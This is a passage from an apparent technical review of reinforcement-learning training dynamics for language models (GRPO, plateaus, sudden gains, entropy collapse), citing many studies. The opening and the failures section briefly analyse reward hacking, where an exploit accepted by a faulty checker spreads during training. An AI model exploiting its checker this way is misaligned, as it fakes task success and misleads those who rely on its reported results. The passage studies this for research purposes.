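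The result also depends on the checker treating all wrong answers alike. Suppose it accepts 90 percent of correct answers and rejects all wrong ones except those using one exploit, which it always accepts. If the exploit makes up one in a thousand wrong answers at the start of training, J is 0.899. But the exploit earns more reward on average than a correct answer, so its share can grow throughout training. If it comes to make up nearly all wrong answers, J falls to about −0.1. Measuring J before training would not reveal this. Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to change over time, but they tested only fixed ones.

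J can also differ between prompts. If a test suite has J = 0.5 on easy problems and −0.3 on hard problems, the average J may be positive while the model gets worse at the hard ones.

Rad and colleagues extend the model to several kinds of correct and wrong solutions. The speed at which b changes then also depends on how evenly probability is spread among the correct kinds and among the wrong kinds, so the success rate does not always determine what happens next, even for a single prompt. With ten equally common kinds of each, b changes a tenth as fast as with one kind of each. The direction still depends only on J, so the conclusion about learning and anti-learning is more robust than any prediction of timing.

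### GRPO as a damped oscillator

In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) apply a one-variable equation to the whole training set and add details of the optimizer. Their main assumption is a mean-field one, meaning that an average stands in for the many separate parts of a system. The rate of change of the average reward p depends only on p, and p has a single stable fixed point p\* between the reference rate and 1. They take p\* from Mroueh, but Mroueh's recursion can have two stable fixed points even for one prompt.

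Let e = p − p\* be the distance from the resting value. Close to p\*, a plain gradient step with learning rate η changes e by −ηKe, where the stiffness K measures how strongly training pulls p back toward p\*. Most optimizers also use momentum, which repeats a fraction μ of the previous step. For slow changes, the combined rule is approximately

[(1 + μ)/(2η)] e″ + [(1 − μ)/η] e′ + K e = 0,

where the primes are derivatives with respect to the number of steps. This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. Raising μ from 0 to 0.9 nearly doubles the mass and cuts the friction to a tenth.

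Stale data reduce the friction further. If the answers come from a policy K_ref steps old, Ghosh and colleagues let the spring respond to the old position e(t − K_ref), which is about e − K_ref e′ + ½K_ref² e″. The friction coefficient then becomes (1 − μ)/η − K·K_ref. Training keeps pushing after p has passed p\*, because the answers still describe the earlier policy. The friction is negative, and oscillations grow, if

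K·η·K_ref > 1 − μ.

With μ = 0.9 and Kη = 0.001, the limit is a delay of 100 steps. Without momentum it would be 1,000.

These limits are rough. The approximation for the old position is reliable only when Kη·K_ref/(1 − μ) is much smaller than 1, but at the limit it equals 1. Without the approximation, the delayed equation gives a first limit of about 148 steps instead of 100. When clipping does not interfere, GRPO's probability ratios also correct the average update for the policy's movement since sampling, so only σ remains out of date. The model delays the whole pull toward p\*, so it probably overstates the effect of stale data.

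Ghosh and colleagues tested the instability only in a softmax bandit, a toy policy that chooses directly among eight answers with fixed rewards and has no sampling noise. They measured K in a separate stable run and then increased the delay. At short delays, the average reward approached its resting value smoothly. At longer delays it overshot that value, and at still longer delays it oscillated. For low learning rates and long delays, the oscillations began close to the predicted limit. The oscillations stayed bounded because the average reward cannot exceed the highest reward. No language model in the study came near the limit.

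### Group size as temperature

In this model, the group size G affects only the noise, not the average curve. An average over G answers has a variance proportional to 1/G, so the variance of the success rate around p\* is also proportional to 1/G. Quadrupling the group size therefore halves the typical fluctuation. For a linear spring, the fluctuations follow a Gibbs distribution with energy ½Ke² and a temperature proportional to 1/G. Unlike the posteriors of singular learning theory, this distribution is over success rates near one resting point, not over parameters.

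But GRPO estimates σ from the same small group, so G also affects the average push. For a single prompt whose answers are marked either correct or wrong, a short calculation shows that the average push on the log-odds of success equals the average standard deviation of rewards within a group. At a success rate of 50 percent, the push is about 1.2 times as strong with 16 answers per group as with 4. At 5 percent, it is 1.9 times as strong, mostly because small groups are more often entirely wrong. A larger group therefore speeds up learning and reduces noise, and the speedup is greatest on hard prompts.

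Ghosh and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, using groups of 4 and 16 and two random seeds per setting. They fitted the average reward with

p(t) = p\* − (p\* − p₀)(1 + ωt) e^(−ωt),

which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. With p₀, p\* and ω as fitted constants, R² was at least 0.91 for all six training curves. For held-out reward it was 0.92 to 0.98 with groups of 16 but only about 0.55 to 0.69 with groups of 4, which they attribute to infrequent measurements.

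A good fit to an S-shaped curve is weak evidence for this mechanism. The formula describes a spring with just enough friction to prevent overshooting, but Ghosh and colleagues say their runs had far more friction. With that much friction and μ = 0.9, the inertia from momentum would fade after about ten steps and could hardly explain a long slow start. Rare successes also produce slow starts, without any inertia.

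The two group sizes gave reward curves with similar general shapes and fitted final rewards. But the spread of rewards within groups and the entropy of the policy, which measures how varied its outputs are, both depended on the group size G in ways that the temperature account does not explain. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 26 percent to 40 percent after training with groups of 4, but only to 31 percent with groups of 16. This gap is much larger than the variation between seeds, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the two group sizes as broadly comparable.

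They also recorded the share of prompts whose answers all received the same reward and which therefore contributed no update. That share grew during training, most for the 7-billion-parameter model. A flat reward curve may therefore mean either that each prompt has reached its resting value or that most prompts have stopped contributing updates.

### Fitted compute curves

A fitted curve can be useful even without a mechanism behind it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the average success rate R after an amount of computation C by

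R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B].

R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed to reach half the total gain, and B sets the steepness. With B = 2, close to the value for their best recipe, reaching 90 percent of the total gain takes nine times as much computation as reaching 10 percent.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model. They measured success on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem. In the largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated it to 100,000, and the later measurements followed it closely. This is a harder test than fitting a finished curve, which is what Ghosh and colleagues did. Across three repeated runs of Khatri and colleagues' recipe, the fitted ceiling varied by about 0.02. Most of the fits leave out roughly the first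 1,500 GPU-hours, so they provide little evidence about slow starts.

The success of the extrapolation does not show that this formula is better than others. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares it with a straight line in log C, which has no ceiling, and reports an average R² above 0.99 for both. Extrapolation to twice the computation worked well in mathematics but less well in coding and planning. The paper also notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most computing budgets.

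The sigmoid and the oscillator differ most in their predictions for the end of training. At ten times the computation needed to reach half the gain, the sigmoid with B = 2 predicts that 1 percent of the gain remains. If computation grows in proportion to steps, the oscillator predicts that about a millionth remains. In Rad and colleagues' equation with a perfect checker, the gap to the limit also shrinks as a power of time, as the inverse square, but the limit is a success rate of 1, whereas the fitted ceiling for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.61.

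Differences in how quickly performance improves on each prompt could produce the power law by themselves. Suppose that performance on each prompt approaches its limit exponentially, as in the oscillator model, but at a different rate, and that the share of prompts with a rate below x is proportional to x² for small x. Late in training, only the slowest prompts are still far from their limits, and the average distance from the limit falls as 1/C², although no single prompt follows a power law. The average can therefore be smooth and predictable without showing how performance on any one prompt improves, and a single rate describes both only if the rates are similar across prompts.

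The ceiling is similarly ambiguous. A value of 0.61 could mean that the model solves every problem 61 percent of the time, or that it always solves 61 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. Khatri and colleagues used no KL penalty. Without one, and with an accurate checker, the success rate in the one-prompt equations rises to 1 on any problem where it starts above 0, so the ceiling would be the share of problems that the model can solve at all. But the ceiling also depends on details of the optimization that these equations leave out, since computing the final layer's outputs at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison.

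Khatri and colleagues also varied the group size from 8 to 32 while keeping the total number of answers per batch fixed, and the fitted curves barely changed. This agrees with the oscillator model's prediction for the average curve, but their recipe also makes group size matter less because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's own. For a given batch standard deviation, the average push grows by only about 11 percent between groups of 8 and 32, at any success rate.

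The choice of prompts made more difference. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues permanently removed each prompt once the model solved it at least 90 percent of the time, and the fitted ceiling rose. Removing these prompts doesn't change the current policy or its average success on held-out problems, but it directs later training toward prompts that can still produce both correct and wrong answers. A model of training would have to track the distribution of success rates across prompts, as well as their average, to predict this effect.

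## Long plateaus and sudden gains in fine-tuning

Prompts that the model almost never solves provide very little training signal, because the policy has to produce a correct answer before an update can reinforce it. As correct answers become more common, the updates get stronger and produce still more of them. Because of this feedback, a success rate can stay near zero for most of a run and then rise quickly, even though nothing changes abruptly in the model or the training rule.

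### Escaping from rare success

Treat one prompt like the earlier two-action example, in which p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) is the probability of a correct answer and the average policy gradient is p(1 − p). A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. If time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, then

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

One factor of p comes from the rarity of correct answers, since only they produce an update. The other arises because a given change in θ barely moves a tiny probability. Integrating the equation gives the time to get from p₀ to a success rate of one half:

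T = 1/p₀ + 2 ln[(1 − p₀)/p₀] − 1/(1 − p₀).

For p₀ = 0.001, this is 1,013 units, and the success rate is below 1 percent for 905 of them. The climb from 10 to 90 percent takes only 27 units. On a graph, the run looks like a flat line followed by a jump.

GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), which changes the equation to dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]^(3/2) and cuts the escape time to 63 units. This calculation uses the exact standard deviation, but in practice GRPO estimates it from a small group of answers. At p = 0.001, only 0.8 percent of groups of 8 contain a success. When a group contains one success, GRPO gives that answer a weight of 2.6, compared with 31.6 under the exact standard deviation. Averaging over all possible groups of 8 gives an escape time of 387 units.

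| Training rule | From 0.1% to 1% | From 1% to 50% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 905 | 108 | 1,013 |
| GRPO with groups of 8 | 343 | 44 | 387 |
| GRPO with exact standard deviation | 43 | 20 | 63 |
| Supervised training on a correct answer | 2.3 | 5.6 | 7.9 |

Supervised training is so much faster because the correct answer is always in the data, which removes one factor of p.

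The figure of 387 is an average, and individual runs vary widely by chance. The first success takes about 125 groups on average, but 45 percent of runs would still have had none after 100 groups. The RL perceptron's plateau also comes from rare rewards.

### When easy problems unlock hard ones

A model can improve on a prompt without first succeeding on it, because training on other prompts changes the same weights. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) works out when this improvement is smooth and when it is delayed.

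In the task, the model receives a starting state and L operations, which it has to apply in order. This is like tracking a deck of cards through L known shuffles. There are d possible states, and the model earns a reward only if the final state is right. The model is a one-layer transformer whose feedforward part can already apply a single operation and stays frozen. Reinforcement learning trains only the attention, which has to find the next operation in the prompt. At the start of training, the attention is spread evenly over all L operations.

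By symmetry, the whole attention matrix reduces to essentially one number, q, the score that attention gives to the correct position. Write Δ for the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated one. When wrong operations from the prompt get little enough probability, the success rate is about Δ^L, plus a 1/d chance of guessing, and the push on q is proportional to

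Δ^L (1 − Δ).

If Δ is 0.9, the model gets about 59 percent of five-step problems right, 21 percent of fifteen-step problems and 0.9 percent of 45-step problems. Δ is also lower on longer problems because attention has more positions to choose from. Huang and colleagues prove that training on a single short length succeeds. For a single long length, the initial gradient shrinks exponentially with the length L, and the policy stays near chance. Supervised training with a label for every step escapes this flat region.

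They then train on an equal mix of problem lengths, each R times the one before. Every length trains the same q, so the short problems raise q until longer ones start to produce a signal. They call a length visible when its success rate reaches 1 percent and mastered when it reaches 99 percent. Let η be the learning rate, L_max the longest length, and C a constant that measures how decisively the frozen layer applies one operation.

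If R is large, the wait between mastering one length and seeing the next is, apart from logarithmic factors,

(L_max/η) × d^(C − 1).

Once the next length is visible, the model masters it within about (L_max/η) × L steps, where L is that length. This is far shorter than the wait when d is large. If R is moderate, the wait is at most about

(L_max/η) × d^(CR/(C + R) − 1).

For example, if C = 4 and R = 2, the powers of d are d³ and d^(1/3). With d = 1,000 and the other factors equal, these are a billion and ten.

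The difference comes from the factor 1 − Δ. A much longer problem gives a noticeable signal only once q is very high. By then the model solves the shorter problems almost perfectly, so 1 − Δ is tiny for them and q rises slowly. With a moderate ratio between lengths, problems of the next length start to contribute while the current ones are still raising q, which Huang and colleagues call a relay.

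The theorem uses exact average gradients, so its plateaus do not include time spent waiting for a lucky sample. "Large" here means that R grows without limit as d grows. Any fixed ratio of 2 or more counts as moderate, although the bound on the wait rises toward the large-gap value as the ratio increases.

The experiments support progress from shorter lengths to longer ones more clearly than they support a sudden gain after a plateau. In a small synthetic version with 96 states, a model trained on lengths 5, 15 and 45 together progressed from each length to the next, while models trained only on 15 or only on 45 barely improved. With lengths 5 and 35, performance on the longer one stayed near zero, a plateau without the predicted gain. This version also used operations whose order does not matter, a case the theorem excludes.

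Huang and colleagues also trained two language models to multiply N-digit numbers, using GRPO with groups of 8 for 1,000 steps. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90 percent accuracy within 100 steps when trained on 3-digit or 4-digit numbers alone, but stayed at zero when trained on 5-digit numbers alone. They also trained it on mixtures, comparing all lengths from 3 to 9 with only 3, 6 and 9. For the larger Qwen3-4B-Base, they compared lengths 4, 6 and 10 with lengths 4, 10 and 18. In the closely spaced mixtures, accuracy on each length rose sharply soon after accuracy on the previous one. In the widely spaced mixtures, accuracy on the middle length had a long plateau and accuracy on the hardest stayed at zero.

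The comparison for the smaller model is cleaner because both of its mixtures go up to 9 digits. Each length gets only a seventh of the prompts in the closely spaced mixture, compared with a third in the other, so more practice on the hardest length cannot explain the closely spaced mixture's advantage.

### Sudden gains on problems the model could not solve

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for sudden gains on programming problems that a language model had never solved in many attempts. Their main test comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a text syntax for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so the solutions could not have been in the model's pretraining data. In the HAS puzzle family, the factory must accept every tape that contains a given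 pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue.

The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Its true success rate may still have been slightly above zero. Each training step samples 768 answers, so even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would give a success about every 13 steps. Sun and colleagues tried several ways to get training started:

| Training on the HAS family | Result |
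|---|---|
| Reward only for passing every test | No progress |
| Reward for the share of tests passed | Levels off after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs passing every test |
| Warm-up on the share of tests, then reward only for passing every test | Under 1% for about 450 steps, then a jump to nearly 100% |
| The same, reusing earlier successful answers | Earlier jump, slower convergence |
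| The same, also showing the model its failed tests | Earlier jump, less stable training |
| Basic puzzles, then a pattern-matching family (REGEX), then HAS | Nearly complete mastery |
| Basic puzzles, then a number-comparison family (COMPR), then HAS | Stays low |

Similar jumps occurred with a 14-billion-parameter model on HAS, and with the original model on REGEX and on programs that simulate bouncing balls. On a harder Manufactoria family, PREPEND, the success rate stayed at zero even with the warm-up.

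The HAS curve has the shape we would expect from the escape equation. Under that equation, a prompt that starts at a 0.1 percent success rate and rises to 90 percent spends 88 percent of that time below 1 percent, or 63 percent with exact GRPO normalization. If this explains the curve, the warm-up works by raising the success rate from almost zero to a level that training can amplify. The explanation is plausible, but the shape of the curve does not prove it.

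Sun and colleagues call the jump a "grokking phase transition". Grokking originally meant that a network fits its training examples perfectly and only much later starts to get new examples right. In the HAS runs, the training score itself jumps, so the name fits only loosely.

Of the two curricula, only REGEX helped, although COMPR is about equally difficult. REGEX and HAS both require finding patterns in a tape, whereas COMPR treats the colors as binary digits. To serve as a relay, an intermediate problem therefore has to exercise the right skill as well as have the right difficulty. The theory of Huang and colleagues contains only one skill, so it cannot represent this requirement.

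Plateaus are much less noticeable when the model starts with a reasonable success rate. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) trained three models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Before training, the models solved between 9 and 33 percent of a harder variant. Their accuracy on GSM8K rose quickly from the start, with most of the gain in the first 500 steps.

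### Counting successes before a run takes off

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured what determines whether a run improves at all. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest 80 percent of the time. In a few games, the key never works and the player needs a hammer. After two failures with the key, the player is more likely to succeed by switching to the hammer.

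The pretraining games were written for the experiment, so the frequency of this switch could be varied, from 1 in 23 decisions after two failures down to 1 in 23,000. The models were then trained with GRPO and tested on nine rules, each with its own obstacle and usual tool. They were evidently learning one general habit, because in 138 of 210 runs they learned to switch on none of the rules, in 53 they learned it on all nine, and in only 19 did they learn it on some but not all. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points.

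The expected number of groups in which at least one answer makes the switch and wins, calculated before training, predicted which runs would take off. A run had a 10 percent chance of taking off when this number was about 10, a 50 percent chance at about 35, and a 90 percent chance at about 80.

The number of groups mattered more than the number of answers. With the same 102,400 answers in total, 9 of 10 runs left the plateau with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. A second success in the same group adds little, so large groups waste some of their successes.

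The count also explained failures that looked permanent. When the pretraining games showed the switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then gave 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level four or eight times as much training. Fifteen learned the switch, compared with the 15.1 predicted from the count.

For a prompt with a success rate of 0.001, getting 35 successful groups of 8 would take about 4,400 groups. But the threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe, and lower learning rates raised it by a factor of two to three. The escape equation also implies that lower learning rates need more successes, because progress in the equation depends on the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

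### The "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The most widely discussed sudden gain in RLVR involves a change in how a model writes. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports DeepSeek's claim that answers grew longer and scores rose during training, and that an "aha moment" occurred in which the model began to reconsider what it had written. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reproduces an example from an intermediate stage of training that includes the sentence "That's an aha moment I can flag here."

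One striking answer cannot show when a behavior first appeared or how fast it spread. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, which does not suggest a start near zero. In the escape equation, a prompt that starts at 15.6 percent reaches one half after about 9 time units, so one would not expect a long plateau. However, an average like this can include problems that start at zero.

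In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the behavior was new by giving DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics questions before any reinforcement learning. The model produced a fair number of self-reflections, including the words "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero reflected more often, but reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. Other researchers also found self-reflection in smaller models before reinforcement learning. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports it occasionally in a pretrained Qwen2.5 model, and *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) reports it at epoch 0 of a replication, the start of training.

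Liu and colleagues offer another explanation for why answers grow longer. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in the answer. If a wrong answer has a weight of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 when the answer is 100 tokens long and −0.00058 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Long wrong answers get a weaker penalty per token, so the policy drifts toward them. When they removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer. Length alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to reflect.

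In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked the word "wait" through the training of many open models. They examined 18 runs that applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that almost never used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed nearly absent, and no similar phrase, such as "hold on", took its place. In the remaining run, its frequency rose from about 0.002 to 0.29 per thousand tokens, so reinforcement learning can occasionally amplify a very rare behavior a hundredfold.

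In most models, the word "wait" came from the training data. In OLMo-3, whose intermediate versions were released, it appeared 0.04 times per thousand tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after the next stage, whose data included written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning from the finished base model then raised the rate from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0. These results weaken the claim that reflection originated in R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. They don't show whether reflection became more frequent gradually or suddenly in that run, because that would require measurements from many points during the run.

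### Telling a transition from a steep curve

A sudden rise in a score may come from the way researchers measure it. Suppose a program has to pass ten tests and passes each independently with probability s. As s rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.95, the chance of passing all ten goes from 0.1 percent to only 4 percent at the halfway point, s = 0.725, and then to 60 percent. Plotting the share of tests passed beside the all-or-nothing score would show the steady progress.

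In the HAS experiment, the share of tests passed levelled off during the warm-up, when almost no programs passed every test. Steady partial progress measured with an all-or-nothing score therefore probably doesn't fully explain the later jump. But the flat stretch may hide a lot of improvement. A rise from 0.01 to 0.9 percent is a ninetyfold gain that would show on a logarithmic axis but looks like zero on an ordinary graph.

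Limits on answer length can also cause artificial jumps. A checker usually marks an unfinished answer as wrong, so the score can rise sharply when answers gradually become short enough to finish. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) shows that tight limits cut off base models' answers far more often than those of their RL-trained versions. This can create or hide a result in which the base model does better when both get many attempts.

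A smooth average, such as a compute curve, can also hide jumps on individual prompts, but per-prompt curves are reliable only with enough samples. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a prompt as solved if at least one of 64 answers is correct. They continued training from the same checkpoint in two ways that differed only in the random sampling of answers. On average, about 120 training prompts became solved and 116 went back to unsolved in the first, compared with about 118 and 103 in the second.

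Many of these changes between solved and unsolved could be due to chance. A prompt with a constant success rate of 1 percent would count as solved in 47 percent of such checks, and its status would change between two checks about half the time. On a separate set of hard problems the balance was more favorable, with 12 newly solved in one case and 8.3 in the other, against 5.3 lost in each, so some of the gains are probably real. Zhu and colleagues also found that wrong answers to prompts that were soon solved had more of their uncertainty near the beginning. This pattern might help identify prompts with a small but nonzero success rate.

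Repeating a run with different random seeds shows how much of the timing is due to chance. If a jump depends on rare successes, it should come at a different step in each run, and averaging over seeds would turn the jumps into a gentle slope. In the chest-and-hammer experiments, runs with identical settings near the threshold ended on opposite sides of it. The published settings for the Manufactoria runs list only one seed, so they don't show whether the 450-step plateau is typical.

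The HAS results look like hysteresis, or dependence on the training path, because training on the same final reward gives zero success when it starts from the original model and nearly 100 percent when it starts after a warm-up. If there are two stable states, as in the RL perceptron with a penalty, the run at zero would stay there however long training continued. If that run is only escaping slowly, it would eventually catch up.

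Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues ran this kind of check by continuing training from runs that had not taken off. Of the 30 continued runs, 21 then took off, compared with 9 of 10 that started from the original model, a difference that could be chance. The failed runs were therefore not permanently stuck. Starting over was worse than continuing because it lost the progress already made. With the same total training, 9 of 10 seeds succeeded in one long run, but only 3 of 10 did when the training was split into eight fresh starts.

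In physics, a phase transition must also get sharper as the system grows. In the large-gap theorem of Huang and colleagues, the rise keeps getting shorter relative to the plateau as the number of states d increases. But the escape equation for a single prompt has the same property. The climb from 10 to 90 percent always takes 27 units of time, while the plateau lasts about 1/p₀, which is a million units for p₀ = 10⁻⁶. This kind of sharpening may therefore only mean that success was rare at the start.

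A more informative test would plot the final outcome against some setting, as in the RL perceptron's response to its penalty, and repeat this for systems of different sizes. The chest-and-hammer experiments come closest. In them, the chance of taking off rose from 10 to 90 percent as the expected number of successful groups increased eightfold, and the curve was about equally steep for models with 1.3 million and 85 million parameters.

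## Sudden failures in fine-tuning

Performance can fall as abruptly during training as it rises. Success rates collapse, an agent starts to repeat itself, or a model learns to exploit its checker instead of solving the problem. Some of these failures occur because the optimizer is unstable and its updates move the policy away from solutions that score higher on the training objective. Examples include the RL perceptron's penalty trap and the oscillations caused by stale data. In other failures, the bad behavior itself scores higher on the objective, and training moves the policy toward it. The KL-tilted policy, the posterior over regret and Rad and colleagues' equation for faulty checkers can all represent this kind of change. The training reward usually distinguishes the two kinds of failure, since it falls when the optimizer fails and holds steady or rises when the new behavior scores higher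 on the objective.

### Entropy collapse

The entropy of a policy at one point in an answer is

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

summed over the possible next tokens a. It is zero when one token is certain and log k when k tokens are equally likely. In RLVR, entropy often drops sharply. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop: reinforcing successes concentrates the policy, a concentrated policy finds fewer new successes, and the next updates reinforce an even narrower set of answers.

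Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a formula for one step of this loop. If each token in each context has its own adjustable score, a small policy gradient step with learning rate η changes entropy by about

ΔH ≈ −η × covariance of log π(a) and π(a) A(a),

where the advantage A(a) is how much more reward token a earns than the policy's average.

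Suppose the policy gives one token probability 0.9 and another 0.1, so its entropy H is 0.325. Under the formula, entropy falls by 0.036η if only the common token earns a reward, and rises by the same amount if only the rare one does. Entropy therefore falls when training mostly rewards what the model already tends to write. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training and followed a curve similar to the rate of entropy loss. The covariance was larger on easier prompts.

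Some loss of entropy is unavoidable, because a policy that is always right gives no probability to wrong answers. But policy gradient also reduces variety among the correct answers. Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.3, correct answer B with 0.1 and a wrong answer with 0.6, and each answer has its own score. The average update to an answer's score is proportional to its probability, so A gains more than B although both earn the same reward. By the time the success rate reaches 99 percent, the ratio of A to B has risen from 3:1 to about 24:1. This calculation uses exact average gradients, so the change in ratio is not due to sampling noise.

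The tilted policy would keep the ratio of A to B at 3 to 1, and so would supervised training on a fixed set of correct answers with three As for every B. The narrowing comes from the update rule, whose effect depends on how the policy is parametrized. Natural policy gradient, for example, would preserve the ratio. Optimizer instability doesn't explain the narrowing, and neither does the objective, since without a KL penalty every mixture of A and B gets the same reward.

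In a real network, narrowing can also spread between contexts. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits the effect of an update into two parts, one of which depends on how similar the network's internal features are in different contexts. The average cosine similarity was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, where 1 means identical direction. If these similarities are never negative, this part of a rewarded update raises the log-probability of the sampled token more than that of any other token, even in unrelated contexts. This is only a tendency, and the whole update may behave differently because the other part can distinguish contexts better.

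### Trading entropy for reward

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without a KL penalty or entropy bonus. On average, 73 percent of the entropy loss and 76 percent of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. They fitted the relation between validation performance R and entropy H with

R = −a exp(H) + b.

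The quantity exp(H) is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing among. At zero entropy, the formula gives R = b − a, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling on performance. They attribute a and b to the model and its data because three different training algorithms gave the same fitted curve.

The good fit alone is not strong evidence for this law. Performance and entropy both change quickly and then level off, so some smooth curve would link them in any such run. The exponential is also nearly straight at low entropy: as H falls from 0.5 to 0, its slope changes only from 1.65a to a. A harder test was to fit the curve to the first 36 training steps and predict the next 200. The average prediction error for the Qwen2.5 models was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

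Even if the forecast is accurate, performance may be able to improve without using up entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by adding an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy then fluctuated around that level, while accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition kept rising and eventually exceeded that of a run without the bonus. Cui and colleagues caution that the law may not be universal, since other models and off-policy data have shown different patterns.

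The link between entropy and performance also varies by test. Across Jin and colleagues' training runs on mathematics, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89 on a programming benchmark and +0.63 on an instruction-following test. When Ghosh and colleagues trained three small models on GSM8K, entropy fell in all of them, but rewards within groups continued to vary. The model with the highest entropy was the most accurate.

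These results don't show that entropy collapse is a phase transition. In Cui and colleagues' runs, entropy fell fastest at the start and then approached zero gradually. It didn't plateau before dropping, and no setting had a critical value at which the outcome jumped.

### Remedies and a late collapse

One remedy is to raise the upper clipping limit. By default, Jin and colleagues stopped reinforcing a token once its probability had risen by 20 percent since sampling. A token with probability 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 never reaches it, because its probability cannot exceed 1. The limit therefore mostly holds back rare tokens. Raising it to 28 percent prevented the collapse and increased entropy. Loosening the corresponding limit on decreases lowered entropy, because rare tokens could become rarer. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement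 Learning* (2025) analyzes the same two effects in a simplified model.

Jin and colleagues also found that making more updates from each batch amplified the change in entropy, whether entropy was rising or falling. The average direction evidently reverses at some limit between 20 and 28 percent. This reversal resembles the sign change at J = 0 in Rad and colleagues' equation, and plotting final entropy against the limit could show whether entropy jumps or changes smoothly there.

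Cui and colleagues' remedies instead act on tokens with high covariance. Clip-Cov excludes a small random selection of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the ones with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the training library's documentation, reports that once entropy had levelled off under ordinary GRPO, it was more than ten times higher under KL-Cov. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6 to 40.6 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model.

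Several other methods act on tokens or samples with positive weight. *UloRL* (2025) leaves out tokens in correct answers that the model already predicts with high probability, and entropy then rose during training instead of falling. *EntroPIC* (2025) continually adjusts the weights of correct and incorrect answers to keep entropy near a target. Sampling at a higher temperature is less effective because it delays the collapse but does not prevent it, according to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

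Controlling entropy does not guarantee a stable run. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 percent accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000, and never recovered. Meanwhile, its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final result in the required format fell from 95.2 to 1.0 percent. Another method in the same comparison drove entropy almost to zero early in training and still kept 71.0 percent accuracy.

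Unlike the gradual loss of entropy, this failure is sudden. It also looks like an optimizer instability, because the checker still rewarded the behavior that the model lost. With an accurate checker, Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that the success rate keeps rising, so it cannot explain the fall. GRPO's weights do explain why the model might not recover. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, only 1.6 percent of groups of 8 contain a correct answer and so produce an update. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* gives a similar explanation, noting that most updates around the collapse had neither differences in reward nor tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. Why the answers started getting longer remains unclear.

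### Collapse in multi-turn agents

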